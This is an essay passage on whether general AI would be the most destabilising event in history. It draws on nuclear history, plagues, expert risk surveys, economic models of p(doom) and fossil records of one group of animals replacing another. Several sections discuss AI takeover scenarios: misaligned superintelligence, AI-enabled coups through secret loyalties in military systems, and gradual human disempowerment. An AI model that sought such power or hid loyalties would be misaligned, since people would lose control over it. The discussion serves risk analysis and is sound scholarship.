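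Famine after a nuclear war might kill more people than the bombs themselves. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than five billion people could die of famine after a war between the United States and Russia. They assumed that 4,400 warheads, each about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would set cities on fire, and that the fires would lift 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. They also assumed that international food trade would stop. For a war between India and Pakistan, they estimated more than two billion deaths.

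The amount of soot is the most disputed assumption. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the climate for long. Cities with less to burn, or a war aimed mainly at missile silos, would produce less soot. The estimate of five billion deaths is for a very bad case, and even then some people would survive.

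People who knew about nuclear weapons predicted very different futures. In 1946, the American government proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, and some scientists thought only a world government could prevent a war. In 1954, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, said that children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". The next year, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In 1960, the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race went on. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

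The effects of nuclear technology have so far been much less dramatic than people hoped or feared. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but no country has used one in war since 1945, and nuclear power provides about a tenth of the world's electricity.

Governments have partly reversed the build-up of nuclear weapons. The stockpile has fallen by more than 80% from its peak, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But governments can't destroy the knowledge of how to build more. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology because both can cause irreversible harm around the world. A nuclear war could cause such harm, but having the weapons is easier to reverse.

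### The Black Death and the Americas

Muehlhauser also estimated the share of humanity killed by the deadliest events that lasted no more than about three decades. The Black Death of 1345–1353 comes first at about 9.7%, followed by Genghis Khan's conquests at 9.5%. The 1918 flu killed about 3.3%, the Second World War about 2.9% and the First World War about 0.8%.

These figures are less exact than they look. For the Black Death, Muehlhauser used about 38 million deaths, the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of a low estimate of 21 million and a high estimate of 68 million. The low estimate would be about 5% of the world's population at the time, and the high one more than 17%. Estimates of the share of Europeans who died range from 25% to 60%.

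Many Europeans thought the plague was the end of the world, but neither it nor the other disasters had a lasting effect on Muehlhauser's measures, and Europe's population recovered within about two centuries. The charts would not show whether a disaster had prevented an earlier industrial revolution, but Muehlhauser doubts that one did. Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in Roman times and no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other conditions were missing.

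His table leaves out the Americas because the deaths there were spread over too long a period. Koch, Brierley and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived there in 1492 and that the population had fallen by roughly 90% by 1600, a loss of around a tenth of humanity. Most died of diseases that Europeans had brought, and conquest and forced labour killed many others.

World averages can hide an event like this. Global income and life expectancy barely moved after 1492, but nearly everything changed within a lifetime for the people of central Mexico and the Andes. Their states fell, newcomers took their land and imposed a religion, and many of their languages disappeared. Their populations later recovered in some places, but their societies did not. For them, the upheaval was probably larger and harder to reverse than the industrial revolution was for anyone. Few people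 in Tenochtitlan or Seville in 1490 could have imagined such an outcome, because neither side knew the other existed.

Any ranking of AI has the same problem. If general AI made the average person richer but wiped out one country, a chart of world income might still show a decade of growth.

### How often disasters kill a given share of humanity

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters to estimate how often catastrophes happen (*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*). He found 85 events that had killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of the seventeen happened after 1500, or about two a century, which is about a 2% chance in any given year.

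Steinhardt also found that an event that kills ten times as large a share of humanity is roughly ten times rarer. By this rule, an event that kills 10% should happen about once in 500 years, or have about a 5% chance of happening in any 25-year period. Hardly any events of that size have occurred, so this estimate depends more on the rule than on examples. Older records are incomplete, which probably explains why the rate seems to rise in the 1500s and again in the 1900s.

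No new technology directly caused any of these disasters, so Steinhardt argues that being new is not enough to put a technology far above the usual rate. He looks instead for features that past killers shared. Epidemics spread because germs copy themselves, and armies are dangerous because people coordinate to seize land or power. He worries about AI because it can be copied, can adapt quickly, and might coordinate and seek power too. His count is good evidence that disasters need some way to reach a global scale, but weaker evidence about AI, because no past killer combined all these features with the ability to plan.

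### Comparing forecasts with forecasts

A fair comparison between AI and earlier technologies sets what people can reasonably expect of AI now beside what they could reasonably have expected at the time. Setting the many possible futures of AI beside the single course of events after 1780 or 1945 can't show that AI has a far wider range of outcomes, because it compares a forecast with a result. Eighty years without nuclear war don't show that the risk was small, just as a drunk driver's safe arrival home doesn't show that the drive was safe. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported that the president had put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even.

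Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects inventions that looked threatening beforehand and counts how many caused human extinction. None did, but so few cases don't justify an estimate of zero risk. The usual correction starts with a prior, a guess made before seeing the record. With Freitas-Groff's prior, the estimated risk after $n$ inventions without an extinction is $0.5/(n+1)$, or about 6% after seven inventions and about 0.6% after eighty. Freitas-Groff's own estimates run from 0.61% to 6.33%, depending on how inventions are grouped.

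Most of that number comes from the starting guess, or prior, and from decisions about what counts as a threatening invention. Freitas-Groff says that the estimates depend heavily on the prior. Better counting also can't fix the fact that the list could never include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to add it.

The same method gives a roughly one in seven chance that an invention that looked potentially transformative beforehand would prove to be transformative. This is a useful warning against excitement about new products. It applies less to general AI, which is defined by its abilities, than to AI models that might or might not lead to it.

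Old forecasts have their own faults. Malthus and Marx both missed the two centuries of growth, so the range of possible outcomes in 1800 was wider than the range they described. Snow was certain of something that didn't happen. AI has also had far more forecasting than industry ever did. Research groups, novelists and companies have spent decades writing scenarios for it, whereas nobody in 1780 was paid to do the same for the spinning machine. Part of AI's apparently wider range of outcomes must come from this extra effort, though it is impossible to say how much.

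### Were nuclear weapons already polarised?

In its first ten years or so, nuclear technology may have had both extremely good and extremely bad possible outcomes. Well-informed people could imagine permanent peace under a world authority and almost free energy, but also the end of civilisation. The best outcomes came to seem less likely as the Cold War set in and power stations proved expensive. By the 1960s, most informed people expected either a tense peace or a catastrophe.

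General AI would again make extremely good outcomes possible, because a system able to plan an attack could also look for cures or cheaper energy. The possible outcomes would also be more varied. Those of a nuclear war would differ mainly in how many people survived and whether they could rebuild, while those of general AI would also differ in who or what was in charge and what they wanted.

General AI might also be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. Almost everyone would lose a nuclear war, so rivals share a reason to avoid one, but a company or government could expect to benefit from building general AI first. AI also earns money every day, so holding back means giving up revenue, unlike leaving a missile in its silo.

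These differences support the claim about range only if general AI would be powerful enough to produce both extremes. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it would be. The IMF's magazine also advises caution about extreme predictions, and points out that 200 years of new technology have not produced ever-rising unemployment. But each of those technologies left people with other work to move to, and general AI might not.

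In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) finds that general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, usually transform societies very gradually. But if AI eventually replaced human labour in most fields, he thinks its closest parallels would be the arrival of farming and the industrial revolution. In a 2018 talk, he also warned against assuming that AI would be destabilising, because so few people had studied the question.

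People already can't abandon farming or industry without mass death, so general AI could hardly be harder to reverse than either unless it led to extinction or to an order that nobody could ever change. The strongest case for calling it the most destabilising event is that it might combine the reach of industry with the speed of the atomic bomb and a wider range of possible outcomes than either. No earlier event combined all three, but the claims about AI are all forecasts.

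| Case | Size | Speed | Range of end states, as seen beforehand | Difficulty of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Changed nearly every part of life | Thousands of years | No forecasts; probably moderate | Practically irreversible once populations grew |
| Industrial revolution | Largest change on Muehlhauser's measures | Decades in Britain, over a century worldwide | Wide in kind, with few extremes | Practically irreversible |
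| Nuclear weapons | Limited so far; a war could kill billions | Under seven years from fission to first use | Extreme at both ends early on, later mostly at the bad end | Stockpiles can shrink, but the knowledge remains |
| Black Death | About 10% of humanity | Eight years | No useful forecasts; many feared the end of the world | Population recovered in about two centuries |
| Americas after 1492 | About 90% of the region, a tenth of humanity | About a century | Almost nobody could have foreseen it | Irreversible for the societies destroyed |
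| **General AI (forecast)** | At least as large as industry, if it replaces most human labour | Disputed, from a few years to many decades | Wide and extreme at both ends, if it brings great power | Disputed, and possibly permanent |

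## Whether the outcomes are polarised or graded

The possible outcomes of general AI can range widely and still be mostly middling. Several surveys have asked experts to divide their probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and the answers show whether those experts expect polarised outcomes.

### Five kinds of outcome

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of about 549 people (31%) replied. They asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Each person then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe.

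The research group AI Impacts used almost the same question in a much larger survey in October 2023. As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the group invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part. This survey set a stricter standard for the machines, which had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

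Someone who spread their probability evenly over the five categories would give 20% to each, so 40% to the two extremes together. Giving the extremes more than 40% would lean towards polarised outcomes, and giving them less would lean towards the middle. The table shows the average percentages. The 2023 figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Respondents | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad | Both extremes |
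|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43) | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| Conferences on general AI (72) | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 52 |
| Greek AI association (26) | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 37 |
| Most-cited AI authors (29) | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 28 |
| All of Müller and Bostrom's respondents (170) | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 | 42 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (2,704) | 23 | 29 | 21 | 18 | 9 | 32 |

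Müller and Bostrom's overall figure of 42% for the two extremes is barely above what an even spread would give, and it depends heavily on people from the general AI conferences, who sent 72 of the 170 replies. Without them, the figure falls to about a third. They were also the only group whose answers were clearly polarised, with twice as much probability on "extremely bad" as on "on balance bad". Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that the field should return to general AI, so they may have been unusually ready to expect extreme outcomes, whether good or bad.

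The 2023 respondents put 32% on the extremes, eight points less than an even spread would give, and their largest share on "on balance good". As a group, then, AI researchers do not expect polarised outcomes. But they consider the extremes far more likely than most people would for an ordinary invention, and they put 9% on an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The 40% benchmark is only a rough guide, because the categories are not equally wide. AI Impacts gave "rapid growth in human flourishing" as its example of an extremely good outcome and "human extinction" as its example of an extremely bad one. The industrial revolution could meet the first description, so some of the 23% probably refers to futures well short of utopia. A total near 40% is also hard to interpret, because people who had no idea might enter an even spread.

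### The question about extinction

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents put the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 18.3% on average, with a median of 10%. The 2023 figures were 16.2% and 5%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

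These figures cover only bad outcomes, so they cannot show polarisation. Someone could give extinction an 18% chance and expect a mild improvement otherwise. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts used to find respondents. The answers were more than 18 months old when they came out.

Small changes in wording also moved the answers by as much as a year of AI progress did. In 2023, the average for "extremely bad" was 9% in the five-way question but 16.2% when AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment directly. The average rose to 19.4% when another version asked about the same disaster happening because people could not control AI, even though that is only one way the disaster could happen and so cannot be more likely than the disaster itself. Different people answered the two versions, so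 no individual was inconsistent, but a difference of a few percentage points clearly means little.

The question also groups together outcomes that differ enormously for the people affected. In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, for example, some people survive but have no power, and a respondent could reasonably put that in the same category as everyone's death.

### What forecasters say

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about different death tolls from AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues note. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with a strong record of prediction, gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 12% and 2%. So both groups thought such a catastrophe would most likely leave survivors.

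In late spring 2026, the institute again asked experts and forecasters about a catastrophe of that size. According to Insider.gr's account of a Bloomberg article on the results, AI will probably not kill everyone, but the odds remain worryingly high.

A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be an extreme event, but the world could still end up in a middling state, as it did after the Black Death. Forecasts of catastrophe are therefore weaker evidence for polarised end states than they seem.

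### What an average can hide

Suppose five experts are each certain of a different one of the five outcomes. Their average probability for each outcome is 20%. Five other experts have no idea what will happen, so they each give every outcome 20%, and their averages are the same. The averages alone therefore can't distinguish experts who disagree completely from experts who are all unsure.

An average forecast can also look polarised when no individual forecast is split between extremes. If half of a group is certain of paradise and the other half is certain of extinction, the average gives each outcome a 50% chance, even though every member expects only one. Forecasts support the wide-outcomes position only if individual forecasters consider both extremes plausible.

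In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 64% of researchers gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. AI Impacts concludes that there are few confident optimists or pessimists. Most respondents seem to be uncertain across the whole range, which supports the claim that outcomes are diverse more than the claim that they are polarised.

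A few very high answers can also pull up an average. If ten people answered the extinction question with 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 74%, their median would be 5% and their average 16.2%, as in the 2023 survey. Without the 74% answer, the average would fall to 9.8%. The survey's actual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study that put the same question to 241 AI models. The models' answer of about 10% adds little evidence, because they learned from human writing, including writing about this risk.

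Individual researchers' estimates from September 2026 are even harder to combine. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The average of the three is 43%, but it isn't meaningful because the estimates cover different periods and conditions.

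Irving's estimate comes from Palisade Research's series of video interviews with researchers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found people through its own contacts and acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative. Most of those who agreed to take part had something to say.

### The all-or-nothing view

Some people who work on AI safety expect polarised outcomes because they think everything depends on whether the first superintelligence is aligned. They expect a misaligned one to kill everyone and an aligned one to solve every other problem, from cancer to war.

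William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue against this view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI that can do research to compress a century of progress into a decade or less. At that pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours. New weapons, claims to resources in space and questions about what people owe to digital minds could all arrive within a few years. Even if AI were perfectly aligned, governments could make bad decisions about these issues that would be hard to reverse.

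Aligned AI could also serve a dictator, so solving alignment would remove only one route to disaster.

A supporter of the all-or-nothing view can reply that a superintelligence would soon be able to advise on all these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some of them to later AI systems. But other problems may come before the AI that could solve them, and rulers can ignore good advice, as a president who wants to stay in office for life might.

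### Surviving without flourishing

In *Better Futures*, an essay series also published in 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that humanity could survive and still miss most of what it could have achieved. In their basic calculation, they multiply the chance of survival by the value of the future that would follow, measured as a share of the best future possible.

If the chance of survival is 80% and a typical surviving future is worth 10% of the best one, the expected value is 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while doubling the value of surviving futures to 20% would raise it to 16%.

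The result depends on the 10% figure, which may look far too pessimistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a low figure in *No Easy Eutopia*, arguing that a single serious moral mistake could deprive a civilisation of most of its possible value. Many educated people in the past saw nothing wrong with slavery, and people today may be making a similar mistake about farm animals. A rich and peaceful future could depend on billions of digital minds that suffer without anyone noticing.

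Several moderate failures can also combine into a very large one if the value of the future is the product of several factors. Suppose a good future depends on five things, such as freedom, the right population size and the fair treatment of digital minds, and a civilisation gets each of them half right. Multiplying the five scores makes the future worth $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of the best possible one, compared with 50% if they are averaged.

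Whether value works like this is a moral question, and many people would answer it differently. Someone might think a world of free, healthy and well-fed people is already nearly as good as a world can be, even if a vastly larger civilisation is possible. The 10% figure would then be much too low.

The series also considers whether people with different values could reach a good outcome by bargaining. One group might care mostly about Earth and another about distant galaxies, so each could give the other what it valued less. But a group could also threaten to create something that another group hated, and such threats could destroy much of the value gained by bargaining.

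*Better Futures* thus holds that the value of the future depends on more than survival, but it does not predict an even spread of outcomes. If most futures that avoid extinction are worth only a small fraction of the best possible future, they are closer in value to extinction than to the best.

### Futures in the middle

Many futures lie between utopia and extinction. In a 2023 essay, *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak describe five possible worlds. They first ask whether progress in AI will fizzle out. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilisation will continue in a form that people today would recognise, and whether the result will be good or bad.

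The answers produce two quite different kinds of bad scenario. In "AI-Dystopia", civilisation continues, but AI makes it more unequal and gives governments and companies far more power to watch and control people. In "Paperclipalypse", AI wipes out humanity. Of the two, only "Paperclipalypse" is as extreme as the all-or-nothing view predicts. Its good counterpart is "Singularia", where AI brings a utopia. "Futurama" is good but not extreme, because AI reduces poverty and improves people's lives much as earlier technologies did.

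A small group could also seize power with AI's help, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). If obedient machines replaced soldiers and officials, a head of state or a company boss might need very few supporters. Or someone could build a secret loyalty into military systems that the official owners trusted. Most people would live through such a coup, and their lives afterwards would depend on who had won. A ruler who wanted only money and obedience might leave daily life mostly unchanged.

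*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could also lose influence slowly, without a coup. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. A state that raises most of its revenue from taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken. It is already weaker in some oil-rich states, whose rulers depend less on taxing the population.

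Both futures could later turn into extremes. People without influence might lose their income and then their land, until they could no longer survive. Supporters of the all-or-nothing view may therefore see intermediate outcomes as temporary stages on the way to one extreme or the other. They would need to show that no intermediate outcome could last, which opinion surveys can't do.

Researchers worry about harms short of takeover more often than about takeover itself. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents in the 2024 survey thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and between 69% and 72% said the same of authoritarian control and of growing inequality. The figure was 46% for very powerful AI with the wrong goals. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk as their main concern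 in answer to an open-ended question.

Concern depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so these answers are not forecasts. They may also reflect what researchers had already seen, since deepfakes were common in 2024 and superintelligence did not exist. Support for slower development is also hard to interpret. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A researcher could favour this because of a small chance of extinction or a large chance of job losses.

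### The scale decides how much middle there is

Whether outcomes look polarised depends partly on what people count as valuable. Suppose a scale runs from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best future, in which good civilisations fill 100 billion star systems. A rich and just civilisation that stayed on Earth forever would score about a billionth of a point.

The second scale counts only the remaining lives of people alive now. Extinction tomorrow still scores 0, and 100 means everyone lives out their life in perfect conditions. The scores in the last column below are invented, but most people would probably put the futures in a similar order.

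| Future | Whole cosmic future | People alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction tomorrow | 0 | 0 |
| A harsh dictatorship on Earth | Almost 0 | 30 |
| Life on Earth stays much as it is | Almost 0 | 60 |
| A rich and just Earth | Almost 0 | 90 |
| Good civilisations around 100 billion stars | 100 | 90 |

On the cosmic scale, the first four futures are practically the same and the fifth is incomparably better. On the second scale, the same futures are spread across most of the range, and settling the galaxy adds nothing because hardly anyone alive now would live to benefit.

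A civilisation that filled half the star systems would score 50 on the cosmic scale, so intermediate outcomes are still possible. But a civilisation that could settle a thousand stars could probably settle most of the others, so few futures may stop halfway. A scale that also counted suffering would need negative scores, because a cruel civilisation around every star would be far worse than extinction.

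The choice between the two scales depends on what someone values, not on facts about AI. Someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live has a reason to use the first, while a government deciding whether to allow a new AI system may give far more weight to its present citizens. The second scale seems more useful for judging how much an event would unsettle the world, because a measure that scored a dictatorship and a just society almost the same would miss most of what people mean by upheaval.

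### Growth against the risk of extinction

Even people who count only present lives can disagree about how good the best outcomes are. The Stanford economist Charles Jones shows this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) with a simple model in which AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use AI before switching it off permanently.

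The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call this risk aversion and measure it with a number, $\gamma$. An extra $1,000 means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and the higher $\gamma$ is, the bigger the difference. Let $c$ be consumption, with today's level equal to 1. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about six times a year's consumption, which gives the following values for a year of life:

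$$u(c) = 6 + \ln c \quad (\gamma = 1), \qquad u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c} \quad (\gamma = 2).$$

Both formulas give 6 today, and being dead counts as 0. They differ greatly once people become rich.

| Outcome | Value if $\gamma = 1$ | Value if $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Today's consumption | 6 | 6 |
| Ten times today's consumption | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| A million times today's consumption | 19.8 | Just under 7 |

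If $\gamma$ is 1, another year of AI always adds 0.1 to the value of life, because consumption grows by 10%. It also brings a 1% chance of extinction, which would reduce that value to zero. The expected loss starts at 0.06, which is less than the gain, so society keeps using AI. The loss grows as life gets better, and it equals the gain when the value of life reaches 10. That happens after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer and have run a total extinction risk of about one in three.

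If $\gamma$ is 2, each increase in consumption matters less than the one before, and society stops after about four and a half years. By then people would be 57% richer and would have run a risk of about 4%. The growth rate and yearly risk are the same in both cases, so a modest change in how people value wealth can determine whether a gamble with everyone's lives is acceptable.

The second version also limits how good the outcomes can be. Unlimited wealth could raise the value of life only from 6 to 7, while extinction would lower it to 0, so only the bad outcomes are extreme. The first version has no upper limit.

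Jones adds that AI might help people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra wealth does, so the chance of much longer lives could persuade even cautious people to accept a far larger risk. The strongest case for an extremely good outcome may therefore depend more on medical advances than on greater wealth.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare a wider set of futures, ranging from extinction after a misaligned AI takes over to an abundance that ends scarcity. They calculate what each would mean for human welfare and find that even a small probability of catastrophe, commonly nicknamed p(doom), justifies very large spending on safety. In some cases, the typical person in their model would prefer that nobody built such AI.

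But a model with one typical person leaves out many of the middle futures. Average consumption could rise tenfold because everyone became ten times richer, or because a few thousand owners of AI companies became vastly richer while most people lost their wages. In the model, the two outcomes would be equally good, although the second might closely resemble Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia.

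## How dominant groups were replaced in the history of life

Forecasters have no earlier general AI to learn from, so some writers look to other species. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but people decide whether gorillas still have forests to live in. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans could keep control in a world with much more intelligent machines.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* breaks the reasoning into steps. Humans control the world, and have wiped out many other species, mainly because they are cleverer. If a cleverer "species" appears, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value. AI will be that species. Carlsmith considers this the most succinct argument for AI risk, but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

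The claim that people would lose control is separate from the claim that most of the future's value would be lost. In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, people have lost control, but most of them approve of the result. The comparison with gorillas supports only the first claim, unless the new species would also treat people as badly as people have treated gorillas.

AI Impacts also lists objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense. Calculators are better than people at arithmetic but have no power over them, so the argument has to specify which mental abilities matter. A lone person without tools is not much of a threat to a gorilla, which suggests that human dominance may come less from individual brains than from culture, which lets people store what they learn and pass it on.

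The objection about culture changes the argument more than it weakens it, because AI systems could share knowledge far more easily than people can. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) points out that once a model has learned a skill, anyone with enough computers can run many copies with the same skill.

A different argument is that other species are a poor guide to AI. Natural selection shaped both the old dominant group and its successor, so both needed food and left offspring, and the successor left a living world behind. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could have almost any aims, so nobody can assume that it would also leave a living world behind. AI Frontiers comes close to this view. It describes escaped general AI first as an intelligent invasive species and later as a successor to humanity, and treats the fate of the rest of life as unknown.

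### Competition or an empty place

Biologists distinguish two ways that one group of organisms can replace another. In competitive replacement, one group displaces another by outcompeting it. In opportunistic replacement, a group spreads into roles that another group's extinction has left empty.

The second-species argument predicts a competitive replacement. In *Replacement events among tetrapods* (1992), Michael Benton and Glenn Storrs, palaeontologists at the University of Bristol, tested how common such replacements are among tetrapods, the group that includes amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They plotted when each family lived and sorted the families by habitat, diet and region. They counted a new family as a possible competitive replacement only if it shared a way of life with an older family and either overlapped with it in time or appeared soon after it.

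Only about 5% of cases passed, including the possible displacement of the multituberculates, an extinct group of small mammals, by rodents with a similar way of life. Most new families seem to have taken up ways of life that no likely competitor had at the time. Consistent with this, *Links between global taxonomic diversity, ecological diversity and the expansion of vertebrates* (Sahney, Benton and Ferry, 2010) reports a 97% correlation, over about 400 million years, between the number of tetrapod families and the variety of ecological roles they filled.

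The 5% figure is probably too high for the families studied, because two families can share a way of life without one driving out the other. But the test misses replacements within a family. Biologists put humans, Neanderthals, chimpanzees and gorillas in one family, so the test could not have detected modern humans replacing Neanderthals, which is the closest natural parallel to the second-species argument.

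### Clams and brachiopods

For more than a century, the standard example of competitive replacement was the replacement of brachiopods by bivalves (clams and their relatives) on the seabed. Brachiopods have two shells and look like clams, but the two groups are not closely related. Brachiopods were more diverse than bivalves until about 252 million years ago, but bivalves are far more diverse today. In 1857, the naturalist Louis Agassiz attributed this to the general superiority of clams.

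In *Clams and brachiopods* (1980), Gould and Calloway counted genera (groups of closely related species) before and after the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period. In both intervals, the numbers of clam and brachiopod genera tended to rise and fall together. If clams had been pushing brachiopods out, one group should have shrunk as the other grew. Clams replaced brachiopods as the dominant group because the extinction hit brachiopods hard and clams only lightly.

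Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, reached a similar conclusion from about 332,000 fossil records. During the mass extinction, brachiopods died out at almost twice the rate of bivalves. Bivalves diversified at once in the extremely hot seas that followed, while brachiopods took about two million years longer. The surviving brachiopod orders later returned to their earlier diversity, although bivalves were all around them.

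Competition does happen on a small scale. In one experiment, caging mussels with brachiopods increased brachiopod deaths, especially when there were no predators. Guo and colleagues think such contests were too scattered to affect the fate of the whole group. Lee Hsiang Liow and her co-authors partly disagree because they found that brachiopods produced more new genera after bivalve extinctions. Guo's group replies that the same disasters affected both groups, which makes it hard to tell whether the loss of bivalves caused the increase.

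Clams did have an advantage, probably their tolerance of heat. Someone watching the two groups compete for space in ordinary times would have had little reason to think that heat tolerance would matter most.

### Dinosaurs and their crocodile-line rivals

From about 230 to 200 million years ago, dinosaurs shared the land with the crurotarsans, a group that includes the ancestors of crocodiles. Some crurotarsans were huge four-legged predators, and others ran on two legs or grazed on low plants. Scientists had long supposed that dinosaurs had some quality that let them outcompete the crurotarsans.

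Brusatte, Benton and colleagues (2008) compared the skeletons of dinosaurs and crurotarsans, the group that includes crocodiles, in *Superiority, competition, and opportunism in the evolutionary radiation of dinosaurs*. Using nearly 500 skeletal features, they found that dinosaurs were evolving no faster than crurotarsans and had a narrower range of body types. Dinosaurs were also less common in many places. Then, about 200 million years ago, a mass extinction killed all the crurotarsans except a few lineages of crocodiles, and dinosaurs soon became the dominant large animals on land.

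In the University of Bristol's *Dinosaurs' 'superiority' challenged by their crocodile cousins* (2008), Steve Brusatte says that if people had been placing bets 210 million years ago, "all reasonable gamblers would go with the crurotarsans", the dinosaurs' crocodile-like relatives. He suspects that the dinosaurs survived by pure luck, but nobody has shown that. The crurotarsans' variety of body types does not prove that they were stronger competitors, and dinosaurs may have had an advantage that mattered only during the mass extinction. Some researchers have since suggested that feathers kept dinosaurs warm through volcanic winters.

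So even when natural selection drives a replacement, it can be very hard to predict which group will win. But the kinds of animals that follow may be easier to predict. Some crurotarsans looked so much like dinosaurs that scientists mistook them for dinosaurs. If the crurotarsans had won, the following age would still have had large plant-eaters and large predators that hunted them. This supports one part of the contrast with AI, because similar selection can produce similar results whichever group wins.

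### Mammals after the asteroid

Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years and mostly stayed small. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid struck what is now the Gulf of Mexico, and all the dinosaurs except birds died out. Mammals then spread into the roles the dinosaurs had left. The BBC's *Space is the final frontier for evolution, study claims* calls this the mammals' "lucky break". It is a clear case of opportunistic replacement, since mammals had not displaced the dinosaurs in all that time.

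An AI takeover of this kind would need something else to remove people first, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease. Such a catastrophe seems unlikely to help present-day AI, which depends on people to run power stations and make computer chips. This kind of takeover would become more plausible if robots could do that work.

Dinosaurs also helped to shape the mammals that replaced them, although they could not do so on purpose. Many biologists think that early mammals became active at night partly to avoid dinosaurs, and that this is why most mammals today see fewer colours than birds do.

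### Newcomers that need no disaster

The three cases so far all involve a mass extinction, which could suggest that great expansions of life usually need one. Hoyal Cuthill, Guttenberg and Budd (2020) used machine learning to test this idea in *Impacts of speciation and extinction measured by an evolutionary decay clock*. They mapped which species lived at the same time, using over a million fossil records of almost 200,000 species, and looked for moments when the mix of species changed most.

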